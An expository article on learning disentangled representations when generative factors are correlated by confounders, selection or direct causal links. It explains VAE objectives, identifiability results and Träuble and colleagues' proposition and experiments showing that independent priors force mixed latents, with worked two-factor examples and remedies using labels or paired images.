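# Confounded generative factors and learned representations

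## Generative factors and their common causes

Representation learning is the branch of machine learning that turns raw data, such as the pixels of a photograph, into a short list of numbers that other programs can use. Much of it assumes that data are generated in two steps. First, a few underlying quantities, called the generative factors G1, G2 and so on, take their values. In a photograph of an object, these might be the object's shape, colour, size and position. Then some process, here light and a camera, turns those values into the observation X. X may have a hundred thousand coordinates but only five factors, so a method that recovered the factors would give a compact and readable description of X.

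A model's latent variables, Z1, Z2 and so on, are the numbers it computes from X. A representation is disentangled if each latent variable is a function of only one factor, up to reordering and rescaling. It is entangled if at least one latent variable mixes several factors.

Most methods for learning disentangled representations assume that the factors vary independently, but in real data they seldom do. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of photographs of people, in which foot length and body height are correlated. If these two factors were independent, small feet would be as common among tall people as among short people. Age and sex influence both factors and may account for the correlation. A common cause that makes two or more factors correlated, even though none causes another, is called a confounder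 and written C.

Träuble and colleagues give reasons for representing foot length and height separately, even though the two nearly always increase together and a single latent variable for "size" would describe the photographs more compactly. Their reasons mostly concern what happens outside the training data. A model trained only on people of one sex and one age bracket may later be applied to others for whom the two factors are related differently. Someone may also want to lengthen the feet in a generated picture without changing the height. Separating factors also matters for fairness. If a decision about a person must not depend on a protected attribute, using a latent variable that mixes this attribute with a legitimate one lets the protected attribute influence the decision anyway.

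### Variational autoencoders

An encoder is a function, nowadays usually a neural network, that computes the latent variables from X. The standard way to train one without labels is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which pairs the encoder with a decoder, a second network that computes X back from the latent variables. The designer also fixes a prior p(z), a probability distribution for the latent variables. The usual choice is a normal distribution in which they are independent and have equal variance. For each observation x the encoder puts out a distribution q(z|x), and training maximises, summed over the data,

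E over q(z|x) of [ log p(x|z) ] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ).

The first term is high when the decoder reconstructs x well from z. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior. Several variants encourage independence among the latent variables more strongly. The β-VAE multiplies the second term by a number above 1, while FactorVAE and β-TCVAE add a separate penalty on statistical dependence among the latent variables.

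The factors do not appear in this objective. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2019) point out in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* that reconstruction does little to constrain the coordinates. Applying any invertible function after the encoder and undoing it before the decoder leaves the reconstruction exactly the same. Only the prior and the biases of the network's architecture can then favor some coordinates over others. But the usual prior, an independent normal distribution with equal variances, is unchanged by rotation, so it cannot favor one rotation of the coordinates over another.

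### Why independence is not enough

Identifiability concerns whether any amount of data could distinguish two such sets of coordinates. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a family of distributions P_θ over the observations identifiable if P_θ1 = P_θ2 implies θ1 = θ2, meaning that no two parameter settings produce the same distribution of data. Their counterexample is a simulated coin. A program draws a hidden number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is zero or more. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so the settings (1, 2) and (10, 20) give the same chance, and no number of tosses can distinguish them. In practice, researchers relax the definition and accept recovery up to harmless changes, which for factors are changes in order and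 scale.

When independent factors combine linearly into X, whether they can be recovered depends on their distributions. Normal factors with equal variances cannot be recovered, because of the rotation just described. Non-normal factors lack this rotational symmetry, and independent component analysis (ICA), the classical method for separating mixed signals, recovers them up to order and scale. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti note that ICA still works when one of the factors is normal.

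This result does not hold when the mixing is nonlinear. The simplest argument goes back to a construction by Georges Darmois (1952), which the photographs of people can illustrate. For each person, one can compute the percentile of their height among people with the same foot length. This percentile is uniform between 0 and 100 whatever the foot length, so it is independent of foot length. Together, the percentile and foot length contain all the information in the original pair, since height can be computed back from them. They are therefore two independent "components" of the data, although one of them is just foot length as measured. The construction doesn't require foot length to be a true factor, and it could start from any smooth function of the two measurements that still allows the pair to be recovered. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, generalised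 the construction and showed that infinitely many solutions exist whenever the mixing function is unrestricted. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables*, call it absurd that any observed variable could count as an independent component if independence were the only criterion. Restricting the mixing function helps. For two dimensions, the 1999 paper proves that the solution is unique up to a rotation if the function is conformal (it preserves angles locally) and some further assumptions hold.

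Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, gave the version that people in the field now usually cite. Let there be two or more factors with a density that is a product of one density per factor, so that the factors are independent. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f that turn the factors into new variables with exactly the same joint distribution, while every new variable depends on every old factor almost everywhere. The proof builds f in steps:

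1. Replace each factor by its own percentile, which gives independent uniform variables.
2. Convert each percentile into the corresponding value of a standard normal variable.
3. Apply an orthogonal matrix, for example a rotation, that has no zero entries. The new variables are again independent and standard normal, but each is a mixture of all the variables from the second step.
4. Undo the second step and then the first, which restores the original distributions.

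For two independent factors that are uniform between 0 and 1, a 45-degree rotation gives Z1 = (G1 + G2)/√2 and Z2 = (G2 − G1)/√2 in the normal coordinates. The factor values (0.5, 0.9) then become about (0.82, 0.82). Raising the first factor to 0.6 while holding the second fixed changes both new variables, giving about (0.86, 0.77). The new variables are still uniform and independent, like the factors. A decoder that first undoes f and then draws the picture produces the same pictures with the same frequencies, so a method that has access only to the pictures cannot distinguish the true factors from the scrambled ones.

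The theorem rules out a method that works on all data sets, but Locatello and colleagues note that real generating processes may have structure that a well-chosen method could exploit. They repeat the point in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), where they say that some models may naturally settle on the true factors rather than a scrambled version. Their 2018 experiments with small VAEs suggested that the methods of the time could not be relied on to do this. They trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven data sets, and found that the random seed and the tuning parameters mattered more than the choice of method. They also could not identify the good models without the true factor values.

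The argument so far involves no confounder. Locatello and colleagues state their theorem only for independent factors, though they expect a similar result for dependent ones. Correlation between factors makes the problem worse. If the true factors are independent, they are at least among the many solutions that fit the data perfectly under an independent prior, but Träuble and colleagues prove that this is no longer the case when the factors are correlated.

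### A causal model with confounders

Defining "correct" for correlated factors requires a definition of a factor that does not mention independence. Suter and colleagues give a causal definition. They write the process behind the data as a list of structural equations, each of which assigns the value of its right-hand side to the variable on its left.

- C ← N_C
- G_i ← f_i(those confounders that affect G_i, N_i), for each factor i = 1, …, K
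- X ← g(G1, …, GK, N_X)

The N's are mutually independent noise variables. C may consist of several confounders, each of which may affect only some of the factors. The definition requires that no factor appear in another factor's equation and that C not appear in the equation for X. Suter and colleagues call a process of this form a disentangled causal process, and its factors "elementary ingredients".

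An intervention, written do(G1 = g), replaces the equation for G1 with the constant g and leaves every other equation unchanged. Selecting the cases in which G1 equals g differs from intervening, because those cases also tend to have particular values of C.

In this model, the generative factors do not cause one another, and their common cause C affects the observation only through them. The factors are therefore generally dependent, but they become independent given C. If there are several confounders, we have to condition on all those that the factors share. Setting one factor does not change the distribution of another, so p(g2 | do(G1 = g1)) = p(g2), whereas p(g2 | g1) usually differs from p(g2). The distribution of the observation given the factors, p(x | g), also stays the same when the frequencies of the factor values change. For example, a sample of children contains different heights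 from a sample of adults, but the camera works in the same way.

Finally, C affects X only through the factors, so X contains no information about C beyond what the factors contain. This gives Suter and colleagues some hope that an encoder with limited capacity might recover the factors and ignore the confounder. But the definition requires the list of factors to include everything through which C affects X. For example, age affects foot length and height, and it also shows in the skin and face. If foot length and height are the only factors listed, age also affects the photograph directly, and the definition fails unless features of the skin and face are added as factors.

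### The two-factor example

A case with two factors and normal distributions makes all this computable. Let C, N1 and N2 be independent standard normal variables, and let

G1 = C + N1 and G2 = C + N2.

For example, G1 could be foot length and G2 body height, each measured as a deviation from the average in suitable units, and C could be whatever makes some people bigger than others. Each factor has variance 2. Their covariance is the variance of C, which is 1, so their correlation is 1/2.

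Suppose someone learns that G1 = 2. Half of the variance of G1 comes from C and half from N1, so the best guess is that each contributed 1. A value of 1 for C raises the expected value of G2 by the same amount, hence

E[G2 | G1 = 2] = 1.

The variance of G2 falls from 2 to 1.5, because knowledge of G1 removes some of the doubt about C. Now suppose that someone sets G1 to 2. This cuts the equation G1 = C + N1, so the value 2 contains no news about C, and the equation for G2 has not changed:

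E[G2 | do(G1 = 2)] = 0, with variance 2.

Given C = c, observing G1 and setting it by intervention lead to the same distribution for G2, which is normal with mean c and variance 1 whatever the value of G1. Even when both factors are known exactly, C remains uncertain, and its distribution is normal with mean (G1 + G2)/3 and variance 1/3.

The gap carries over to any feature of X that depends on both factors. Take a feature equal to G1 + G2. Among the cases with G1 = 2 its mean is 3; when someone sets G1 to 2, its mean is 2. Suter and colleagues show that one can compute the second number from passive data, provided that one knows the factor values. One averages over the other factors with their overall frequencies and not with the frequencies found alongside G1 = 2:

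p(x | do(G1 = g1)) = ∫ p(x | g1, g2) p(g2) dg2.

The proposed score for the robustness of a representation is based on the same formula. If there are no confounders, the correction is unnecessary because selecting the cases with G1 = g1 gives the right answer.

### Common cause, direct link or selection

The number 0 in the example rests entirely on the equations, and the joint distribution of G1 and G2 does not imply them. Here is another process. Let G1 be normal with mean 0 and variance 2, and let

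G2 = G1/2 + M,

where M is normal with variance 1.5 and independent of G1. The variance of G2 is 2/4 + 1.5 = 2 and the covariance is 1, exactly as before. A normal distribution is fixed by its means, variances and covariances, so this process produces the same pairs with the same frequencies as the one with the common cause. But here foot length causes height, and E[G2 | do(G1 = 2)] = 1. One can equally let G2 cause G1. Mixed cases fill the space between. If half of the covariance comes from a link from G1 to G2 and half from a common cause, setting G1 to 2 gives a mean of 0.5.

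Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti describe the two-variable version of this as a standard fact: if two normal variables are linearly related, both causal directions have equal likelihood. They add that non-normal noise makes the directions distinguishable in linear models, so the symmetry is partly due to the normal distribution. But that result assumes that the variables are observed and have no hidden common cause. In representation learning, the factors are hidden too, and their hidden common cause is the problem being studied.

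A third source of correlation requires no causal connection. Suppose foot length and height are independent in the population, each with variance 3, and a curator favours people whose feet suit their height, keeping each photograph with probability exp(−(G1 − G2)²/6). Multiplying the population density by this probability again gives a normal distribution with variances 2 and correlation 1/2. This illustrates a general property of Suter and colleagues' model, that the factors become dependent given X, even where no confounder links them, because X is a common effect. For example, someone who knows that G1 + G2 = 3 can work out G2 from G1. A filter that acts on the picture, or on anything else that both factors influence, also makes the factors dependent, but less strongly.

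| Source of the correlation | E[G2 given G1 = 2] | E[G2 given do(G1 = 2)] | E[G1 given do(G2 = 2)] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| G1 causes G2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| G2 causes G1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Selection, with factors set afterwards | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Passive data provide only the first column, which is the same in every row. Interventions on both factors would reveal a direct link and its direction, but would not distinguish a common cause from selection. To do that, one has to include the cases the curator discarded, which would show that the factors are independent in the population. The order of intervention and filtering also matters. If an experimenter sets G1 to 2 before the curator filters the photographs, the mean of G2 among the remaining cases is 1, exactly as it would be with a direct link.

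To produce correlated data, Träuble and colleagues start from collections of computer-generated images in which the factors vary independently, and draw a pair of factor values (c1, c2) with probability proportional to exp(−(c1 − αc2)²/(2σ²)). This is the curator's rule with different constants. Strictly speaking, they study selection, because the rendering program contains no variable that drives both factors in a pair, such as object size and viewing angle. Whether a correlation comes from selection or a common cause doesn't affect what a VAE learns, since training depends only on the joint distribution and not on what produced it, but it does affect what should happen to one factor when the other changes.

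### Which variables are the factors?

A biologist might object to treating height and foot length as two plain factors, on the grounds that both are effects of growth and that only a treatment acting on the whole body can lengthen a living person's feet. Such a treatment is an intervention on C. In the example it raises both factors by the same amount, so an experimenter who mistook it for do(G1 = 2) would conclude that longer feet make people taller.

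The objection applies to the choice of factors as well as the choice of treatment. Let overall size be S = G1 + G2 and proportion be D = G2 − G1. In the two-factor example, S has variance 6, D has variance 2, and their covariance is the variance of G2 minus the variance of G1, which is zero. Since S and D are jointly normal, they are independent. They also determine the photograph just as well as G1 and G2 do. The same data therefore satisfy the definition of a disentangled causal process with a confounder if the factors are G1 and G2, and without one if they are S and D.

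The two descriptions differ in which variables can be changed separately. Setting G1 lengthens the feet at constant height, while setting D at constant S lengthens the body and shortens the feet by the same amount. If a video game character has one slider for each body part, G1 and G2 are the elementary factors, even if they are correlated among the characters players have made. For a growing child, there is at least as good a case for choosing size and proportion. The definition does not settle this choice. It can be applied only after someone has decided which variables can change without affecting each other, and that decision requires knowledge about the process or an experiment.

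Suter and colleagues illustrate their definition with an imagined robot that learns from objects made by 3D printers, where certain shapes come only in some colours. They count shape and colour as elementary, since one can change either without affecting the other, and they treat the printers' capabilities as the confounder. Whether this is right depends on how the restriction comes about. Suppose that half of the objects in a catalogue are rings, all of them red, and half are cubes, of which half are red and half blue. At least three workshops could have produced it:

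- Rings need a soft resin that exists only in red, and cubes a hard resin that exists in both colours. The workshop uses the two equally often. The resin is a common cause, and given the resin, shape and colour are independent.
- An operator picks the shape, and the software then offers the colours in which that shape prints well. Shape causes colour.
- Customers order what they like, two thirds of them rings and half of the orders of either shape red, and the workshop cancels every order for a blue ring. This is selection.

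If the interventions take place before printing, only the first workshop fits the definition as it stands. In the second, changing the order for the shape can change the colour. Once the object is finished, however, painting a ring blue doesn't change its shape in any of the three workshops. Suter and colleagues' interpretation makes most sense when applied to the finished object, with C including everything that happened earlier.

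But if C can contain the entire order, including shape and colour, the factors merely copy their values from it, and any joint distribution fits the definition. The definition then constrains only the effects of interventions, not the correlations between factors. Suter and colleagues assume that in practice there are far fewer confounders than factors. This assumption limits such copying when there are many factors, but does little to prevent it when there are only two.

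A more practical difference between the printer and the two-factor example is their support, the set of value combinations that have non-zero probability. Normally distributed factors have full support. The pair (2, −2) is about 14 times less likely than (2, 2), but a large enough sample will contain cases close to it. The printer's catalogue contains three of the four combinations of shape and colour, while factorized support would require all four. In the first workshop, the fourth combination is missing because positivity fails. Positivity requires that a value which is possible at all remains possible at every value of C, but blue objects are never made in soft resin.

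We can still calculate the share of rings. It is two thirds among the red objects and zero among the blue ones, but it would be one half if all the objects were painted either colour, because paint does not alter shape. We cannot estimate what a robot's camera would record after the objects were painted blue, because the adjustment formula for do(colour = blue) contains the term p(x | blue, ring), and the catalogue has no blue ring from which to estimate it.

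## Why models with independent latent variables mix confounded factors

Suppose a model of the printer's catalogue has one latent variable for shape and another for colour, and its prior makes the two independent. Half of the objects are rings and a quarter are blue, so about one in eight of the pictures the model generates will show a blue ring, although the catalogue contains none. To stop generating blue rings but still generate blue cubes, the model has to mix shape and colour in its latent variables. Träuble and colleagues prove that the same conflict arises for continuous factors whenever they are dependent.

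### The proposition and its proof

Their Proposition 1 concerns a model whose fixed prior p(z) is a product of one density per latent variable, while the true distribution of the factors, p*(g), is not such a product. It assumes that some smooth function f* with a smooth inverse turns the factors' distribution into the prior. The proof also assumes that the decoder first converts z into factor values and then produces the picture from them exactly as the true process does. Under these assumptions, the model's distribution of pictures can equal the true one if and only if the latent variables are entangled.

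In a disentangled model, Z1 = h1(G1) and Z2 = h2(G2), up to reordering, where h1 and h2 are invertible. If Z1 and Z2 were independent, G1 and G2 would be too, because each factor is a function of its own latent variable. But the factors are dependent, so stretching or relabelling each one separately cannot remove the dependence. Any function that does remove it must combine the factors.

To turn this into a statement about fit, Träuble and colleagues compare p*(g) with p_θ(g), the distribution of factor values that the model implies, and derive

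KL( p*(x) ‖ p_θ(x) ) = KL( p*(g) ‖ p_θ(g) ).

The left side is how far the model's average log-likelihood falls below the best possible value. The right side is positive for every disentangled model and zero for a model that uses f*. So at least one entangled model fits perfectly, though most entangled models do not.

The equation assumes that the picture determines the factor values. Without this assumption, the left side can be smaller than the right. For example, if long grass hid the feet in every photograph, a disentangled model could treat foot length and height as independent without fitting the photographs any worse.

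In the two-factor example, the best disentangled model gets the distribution of each factor right but treats the two as independent. Its average log-likelihood per photograph is therefore lower than the entangled model's by the mutual information between the factors, −½ ln(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation. For ρ = 1/2, the difference is 0.144 nats per photograph, so over 1,000 photographs the entangled model makes the data about e^144 times as probable as the disentangled model does. At a correlation of 0.95, the difference per photograph is about eight times as large.

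### Independent mixtures of the two factors

The sum and difference of the factors, which are the size and proportion from the previous section, fit an independent prior because they are independent. The scaled sum (G1 + G2)/√2 has variance 3, and the scaled difference (G1 − G2)/√2 has variance 1. Dividing the scaled sum by √3 gives two independent standard normal variables, as the usual prior requires.

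G1 and G2 − 0.5·G1 work just as well. Their covariance is 1 − 0.5·2 = 0, and their variances are 2 and 1.5. The first latent variable is foot length, and the second is height minus the height expected from foot length. This is Darmois's construction applied to normal variables.

This second solution is no better for editing pictures, although it looks half disentangled. The decoder has to compute height as the second variable plus half of foot length, so raising foot length from 0 to 2 with the second variable fixed raises height from 0 to 1. That is the mean height among people with feet that long, whereas an intervention on foot length would leave height at 0. Changing a latent variable that depends on only one factor can therefore still change another factor in the picture, if the other latent variable is a mixture.

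Rotating the standardised sum and difference by any angle gives another independent standard normal pair, and so another perfect fit. At 30 degrees the first latent variable depends only on G1, and at 60 degrees the second depends only on G2. These two angles differ by arcsin(ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the factors, so they would coincide if the factors were uncorrelated. Halfway between them, at 45 degrees, each latent variable has a correlation of 0.97 with its own factor (ignoring the sign). Proposition 1 therefore rules out perfect separation, but the latent variables can still nearly separate the factors when the correlation is moderate. How badly a trained model mixes the factors depends on which solution training reaches.

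### A prior that can be correlated

The penalty on separation comes from the prior, so letting training adjust the prior can remove the penalty, but the pictures still provide no reason to choose the disentangled solution over the others. Suppose that the latent variables are normal with a correlation r that the model can learn. The true factors, rescaled to variance 1, now fit perfectly with r = 1/2. But all the independent mixtures still fit with r = 0, and foot length paired with overall size (G1 and G1 + G2) fits with r ≈ 0.87. Locatello and colleagues proved that the same difficulty exists for independent factors.

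In *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2020) train on pictures, some of which have labels for the true factors. They minimise a generative loss plus λ times a label loss. They prove that with an independent prior and causally related factors, every disentangled encoder has a positive generative loss, and some entangled solution has a lower total loss unless λ exceeds a threshold. They add that nobody can estimate this threshold in practice, and that a very large λ makes the generative model hard to train. They also prove that if the prior is instead a set of learned structural equations that can reproduce the factors' true distribution, both losses can reach their minimum together, and every optimal encoder is disentangled.

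In this second result, the selection depends on the labels. An earlier model called GraphVAE also learned a graph of dependencies among its latent variables, but from pictures alone, and Shen and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees its latent variables are the true factors. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) replaces the labels for the factors with a prior that depends on another observed variable, such as a class label.

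Even with labels, a learned prior may get the causes wrong. Shen and colleagues' method requires the user to supply at least a causal ordering of the factors. If the user puts foot length before height and leaves C out of the graph, the prior can learn the previous section's equation, G2 = G1/2 + M, and reproduce the data perfectly. Even if the encoder is disentangled, the model would then wrongly predict that setting G1 to 2 raises the mean of G2 to 1.

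### Which mixture a VAE tends to learn

The likelihood is the same for every rotation of the latent variables, and so is the VAE objective as long as the encoder's distribution q(z|x) can take any shape. In practice, designers use a normal distribution with a diagonal covariance matrix, mainly to simplify the computation, so the encoder adds independent noise to each latent variable. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) shows that this choice makes the objective depend on the rotation.

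The argument is easiest to follow for a linear decoder. Let m1 and m2 be the changes in the picture when Z1 and Z2, respectively, increase by one unit, and let the encoder's noise have variances s1² and s2².

1. The noise adds s1²‖m1‖² + s2²‖m2‖² to the expected reconstruction error.
2. The Kullback–Leibler term makes precision costly. Once the noise is small, it grows as −log s1 − log s2, so a given cost fixes the product s1·s2.
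3. For a fixed product, the error is lowest when both latent variables contribute equally to it. It then equals 2·s1·s2·‖m1‖·‖m2‖.
4. Rotating the latent variables changes the lengths of m1 and m2 but not the area of the parallelogram they span. For a given area, the product of the lengths is smallest when m1 and m2 are at right angles.

Rolínek and colleagues prove a local version of this result for nonlinear decoders. It applies when each latent variable is either precise or ignored, which was a good approximation for at least 90 percent of training on every data set they checked.

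Suppose a picture has just two pixels, with brightnesses G1 and G2. Some of the perfect solutions have the following costs.

| Rotation | Z1 | Z2 | ‖m1‖·‖m2‖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.41·G1 + 0.41·G2 | 0.71·G1 − 0.71·G2 | 1.73 |
| 30° | 0.71·G1 | 0.41·G1 − 0.82·G2 | 1.94 |
| 45° | 0.79·G1 − 0.21·G2 | 0.21·G1 − 0.79·G2 | 2.00 |
| 60° | 0.82·G1 − 0.41·G2 | −0.71·G2 | 1.94 |

The sum and difference give the least error from the encoder's noise. The pair closest to the true factors gives the most of any rotation, 15 percent more than the sum and difference.

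*Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) proves that, at the global optimum of a linear VAE, m1 and m2 are the scaled principal components of the data. The first component is the direction in which the pictures vary most, and the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it. This determines the solution when the variances along these directions differ. If the factors were independent and had equal variance, the two pixels would vary equally in every direction, and any pair of perpendicular directions would fit equally well. Correlation between the factors makes the variances differ, and the principal components are then mixtures of the factors.

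The preferred mixture also depends on how strongly each factor affects the picture. If height changed its pixel three times as strongly as foot length changed its own, the principal components would be proportional to G2 + 0.06·G1 and G1 − 0.54·G2. The VAE would then learn something close to height, together with foot length relative to height.

A strong penalty can also remove one of the variables. Lucas and colleagues show that a linear VAE ignores any component whose variance is below its decoder's assumed noise variance. In the two-pixel example, the sum and difference have variances 3 and 1, so an assumed noise variance of 2 leaves only the sum, which represents overall size. Multiplying the Kullback–Leibler term by β has the same effect as multiplying the assumed noise variance by β. Starting with a noise variance of 0.5 and setting β to 4 to try to improve disentanglement would therefore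 merge the two factors into one variable.

Rolínek and colleagues tested their explanation by letting the encoder use a full covariance matrix, which restores the symmetry between rotations. On dSprites, a dataset of simple 2D shapes with independent factors, the β-VAE's disentanglement score fell from 0.33 to 0.12. The decoder also lost most of its tendency towards right angles, which left it close to a random decoder in this respect. So the same mechanism that helps a VAE separate independent factors also makes it mix correlated ones.

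### The experiments of Träuble and colleagues

Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models, 2,880 of them without labels or other supervision, to test how far this carries over to deep networks and pictures with more than two pixels. They used dSprites, Shapes3D (rendered pictures of a coloured object in a coloured room) and MPI3D (pictures of a robot arm). In each training set they correlated one pair of factors by the selection rule in the previous section and drew all the others uniformly. The parameter σ is the permitted deviation from a perfect correlation, as a fraction of each factor's range, so a lower σ means a stronger correlation. For finely graded factors, σ = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 give correlations of roughly 0.8, 0.4 and 0.15.

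They trained six kinds of VAE that encourage independent latent variables: β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and two versions of DIP-VAE. They trained each kind with six settings of its tuning parameters and five random seeds per setting, for a total of 180 models per training set. Each model had ten latent variables.

The main measure is a pairwise entanglement score. A set of decision trees learns to predict each factor from the latent variables, which shows how important each latent variable is for each factor. One then links each factor to the latent variables whose importance for it exceeds a threshold. The score of two factors is the highest threshold at which these links still connect them, so it is high if the same latent variables are very important for both. The table gives averages over 180 models.

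| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | Uncorrelated | Median of other pairs, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and viewing angle (Shapes3D) | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Colour and size (Shapes3D) | 0.29 | 0.28 | – | – | 0.07 |
| Colour and viewing angle (Shapes3D) | 0.25 | 0.23 | – | – | 0.10 |
| Orientation and position (dSprites) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
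| Two movements of the arm (MPI3D) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The effect is large on Shapes3D. It is in the same direction but much smaller on the other two datasets, with a rise of only 0.04 on MPI3D. Models there already mixed factors considerably when the factors were uncorrelated, so correlation could add less mixing.

All six methods showed the effect on Shapes3D. FactorVAE, which directly penalises dependence among the latent variables, scored 0.03 for size and viewing angle when these were uncorrelated and 0.48 at σ = 0.2, the highest of the six. This would be expected from Proposition 1, because a method that enforces independence more strictly has to mix dependent factors more.

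The way the factors are mixed also agrees with the analysis of linear VAEs. In the most disentangled of the 180 models for size and viewing angle at σ = 0.2, one latent variable moved along the line of correlation, changing both factors together, and another moved at right angles to it. The best model at σ = 0.7, where the correlation is 0.15, showed no such pattern. At that correlation, the sum and difference of the factors have nearly equal variances, so the preference for them is weak and other properties of the network may outweigh it.

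Träuble and colleagues also measured unfairness by treating one factor of the pair as a protected attribute and checking how much predictions of the other varied with it. Unfairness rose as the correlation strengthened.

The mixed latent variables still worked for combinations that were effectively absent from training. At σ = 0.2, the largest object seen from the smallest angle is about e^−12.5 times as likely as a well-matched combination, or four in a million. The best model nevertheless reconstructed such pictures, and their latent values lay where linear extrapolation from the training data would place them. Four further models, trained with object colour as one of the correlated factors, had similar latent spaces. In the two-factor example, the pair (2, −2) likewise has its own position, with a sum of 0 and a difference of 4, whether or not such a person appeared in the data, so the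 mixture retains the information about the factors even though it hides them.

### Repair with a few labels or with pairs

If the information survives, a few labels may be enough to recover the factors. Träuble and colleagues found the two latent variables in each trained model that shared the correlated factors, and fitted a linear regression from these to the factor values. With 100 labelled images, the score for size and viewing angle fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at σ = 0.2, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4. With 10,000 labels, the score at σ = 0.2 was still 0.15, which suggests that the remaining mixture was not linear or involved other latent variables.

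In the two-factor example, a regression would undo the mixture exactly, because G1 is half the sum plus half the difference and G2 is half the sum minus half the difference. Regression works less well when the mixture involves more than two latent variables, or when a factor such as colour has no natural order. The researchers tried a small neural network for these cases, with 1,000 labels drawn so that the two factors were independent. The score fell from 0.30 to 0.16 for colour and size, but only from 0.25 to 0.20 for colour and viewing angle. This method also requires someone to find or make pictures in which the factors are not correlated.

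The second remedy changes the training data. The remaining 1,380 models learned from pairs of pictures that differed in exactly one factor, with no label for which one. For each pair, the method estimates which latent variables should be the same in both pictures and averages their values. Such pairs favour a representation with a separate latent variable for each factor. If two pictures differ only in foot length, only one variable in that representation has to change, whereas the sum and the difference both change.

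In 360 of these models, even the pairs followed the correlation. If size changed, the new size came from the sizes that were usual at that viewing angle, so the changes were often tiny. Disentanglement was still much better than without pairs, and often perfect, regardless of the correlation's strength. Results were similar for another 1,020 models, which used pairs in which an experimenter could set one of the factors more freely. But the choice of pairs also determines what counts as a factor. Given pairs of people who differ only in overall size, the same method would learn to treat overall size as a factor.

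### Evidence from later models

Träuble and colleagues (2021) studied small VAEs trained on pictures of simple scenes with one linear correlation at a time. They argue that this case already captures most of the relevant effects, but they do not claim that their conclusions hold for strongly nonlinear dependence.

Nobody seems to have repeated the study at the same scale with diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise step by step and have largely replaced VAE decoders in this field. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) describes existing diffusion-based methods as still encouraging independence between factors. Tests of these methods also use the old collections. In the Shapes3D experiments in *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026), EncDiff, an earlier diffusion-based method, often confused floor hue, wall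 hue and object shape. These factors are independent in the standard version of Shapes3D, so a better decoder has not solved even the easier problem of separating independent factors.

One recent method does not use an independent prior, so Proposition 1 does not apply to it. In *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, Jung, Lee and Hong (2025) exchange latent variables between pictures and train the model to turn every resulting combination into a realistic picture. This relies on factorized support, which correlated factors can have. In tests on Shapes3D, MPI3D and a collection of car pictures, they report that their method had the highest DCI-D of those they compared. This score runs from 0 to 1 and measures the extent to which each latent variable helps predict only one factor. But the factors in the standard versions of these collections are independent,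 so the scores don't show how well the method handles correlated factors. A test with correlated factors would have to score the correlated pair separately, because Träuble and colleagues found that DCI-D tracked the strength of the correlation only when they restricted it to that pair.

Evidence on dependent factors comes from diffusion models that receive the factors as labels rather than having to discover them. Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *CoInD*, trained such models on coloured handwritten digits and then combined what the models had learned about each digit and each colour. When all combinations were equally frequent in training, 98 percent of the generated pictures had the requested digit and colour. The figure fell to 86 percent when some combinations were more frequent than others, and to 7 percent when some were missing. A later paper on the same approach, *Compositional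 World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025), reports beards and other male features in generated faces of blond women, a combination missing from the training data. Larger generative models thus also reproduce dependence between factors, though these experiments do not show how it would affect latent variables that a model must learn by itself.

### Whether to separate correlated factors

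One could take Proposition 1 as an argument against separating confounded factors. If the best description of the data mixes foot length and height, perhaps a good representation should mix them too.

This objection has some force for compression. If the code stores only one number per person, the sum of the two factors leaves 1 of the total variance of 4 unexplained, whereas foot length alone leaves 1.5. The objection is weaker if the code stores two numbers. Storing the factors separately then wastes 0.144 natural-log units per person, or about a fifth of a bit, but only if the code treats them as independent. A code that uses their correlation avoids this waste, so the objection applies to the independent prior rather than to the separate factors.

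Knowing the correlation between height and foot length is useful for prediction. Suppose grass hides someone's feet and we have to guess their foot length from their height, with both measured as deviations from the average. Guessing half the height gives a mean squared error of 1.5, while always guessing 0 gives 2. But in a group where C is 0 for everyone, such as people of one age and sex with an average build, guessing half the height gives an error of 1.25, while always guessing 0 gives 1. So using the correlation helps as long as new cases come from the same population, but it may do harm when they do not.

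The first reason Träuble and colleagues give for separating the factors is that, if their correlation is stored separately, one can replace it when the population changes and keep the factors. This supports separation only in part, because a shift in C alone changes the distribution of the sum but not of the difference, so the mixed representation handles that shift at least as well. Separate factors have the advantage when something changes only one of them, such as a disease that affects the growth of the feet.

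The case for separating the factors is stronger when someone wants to change one without changing the other. Even then, the experiments with unseen combinations suggest that a mixed representation often contains the necessary information. To lengthen the feet at constant height, the user has to change the sum and the difference by equal amounts. The user needs some way to learn this, and a hundred labels may be enough.

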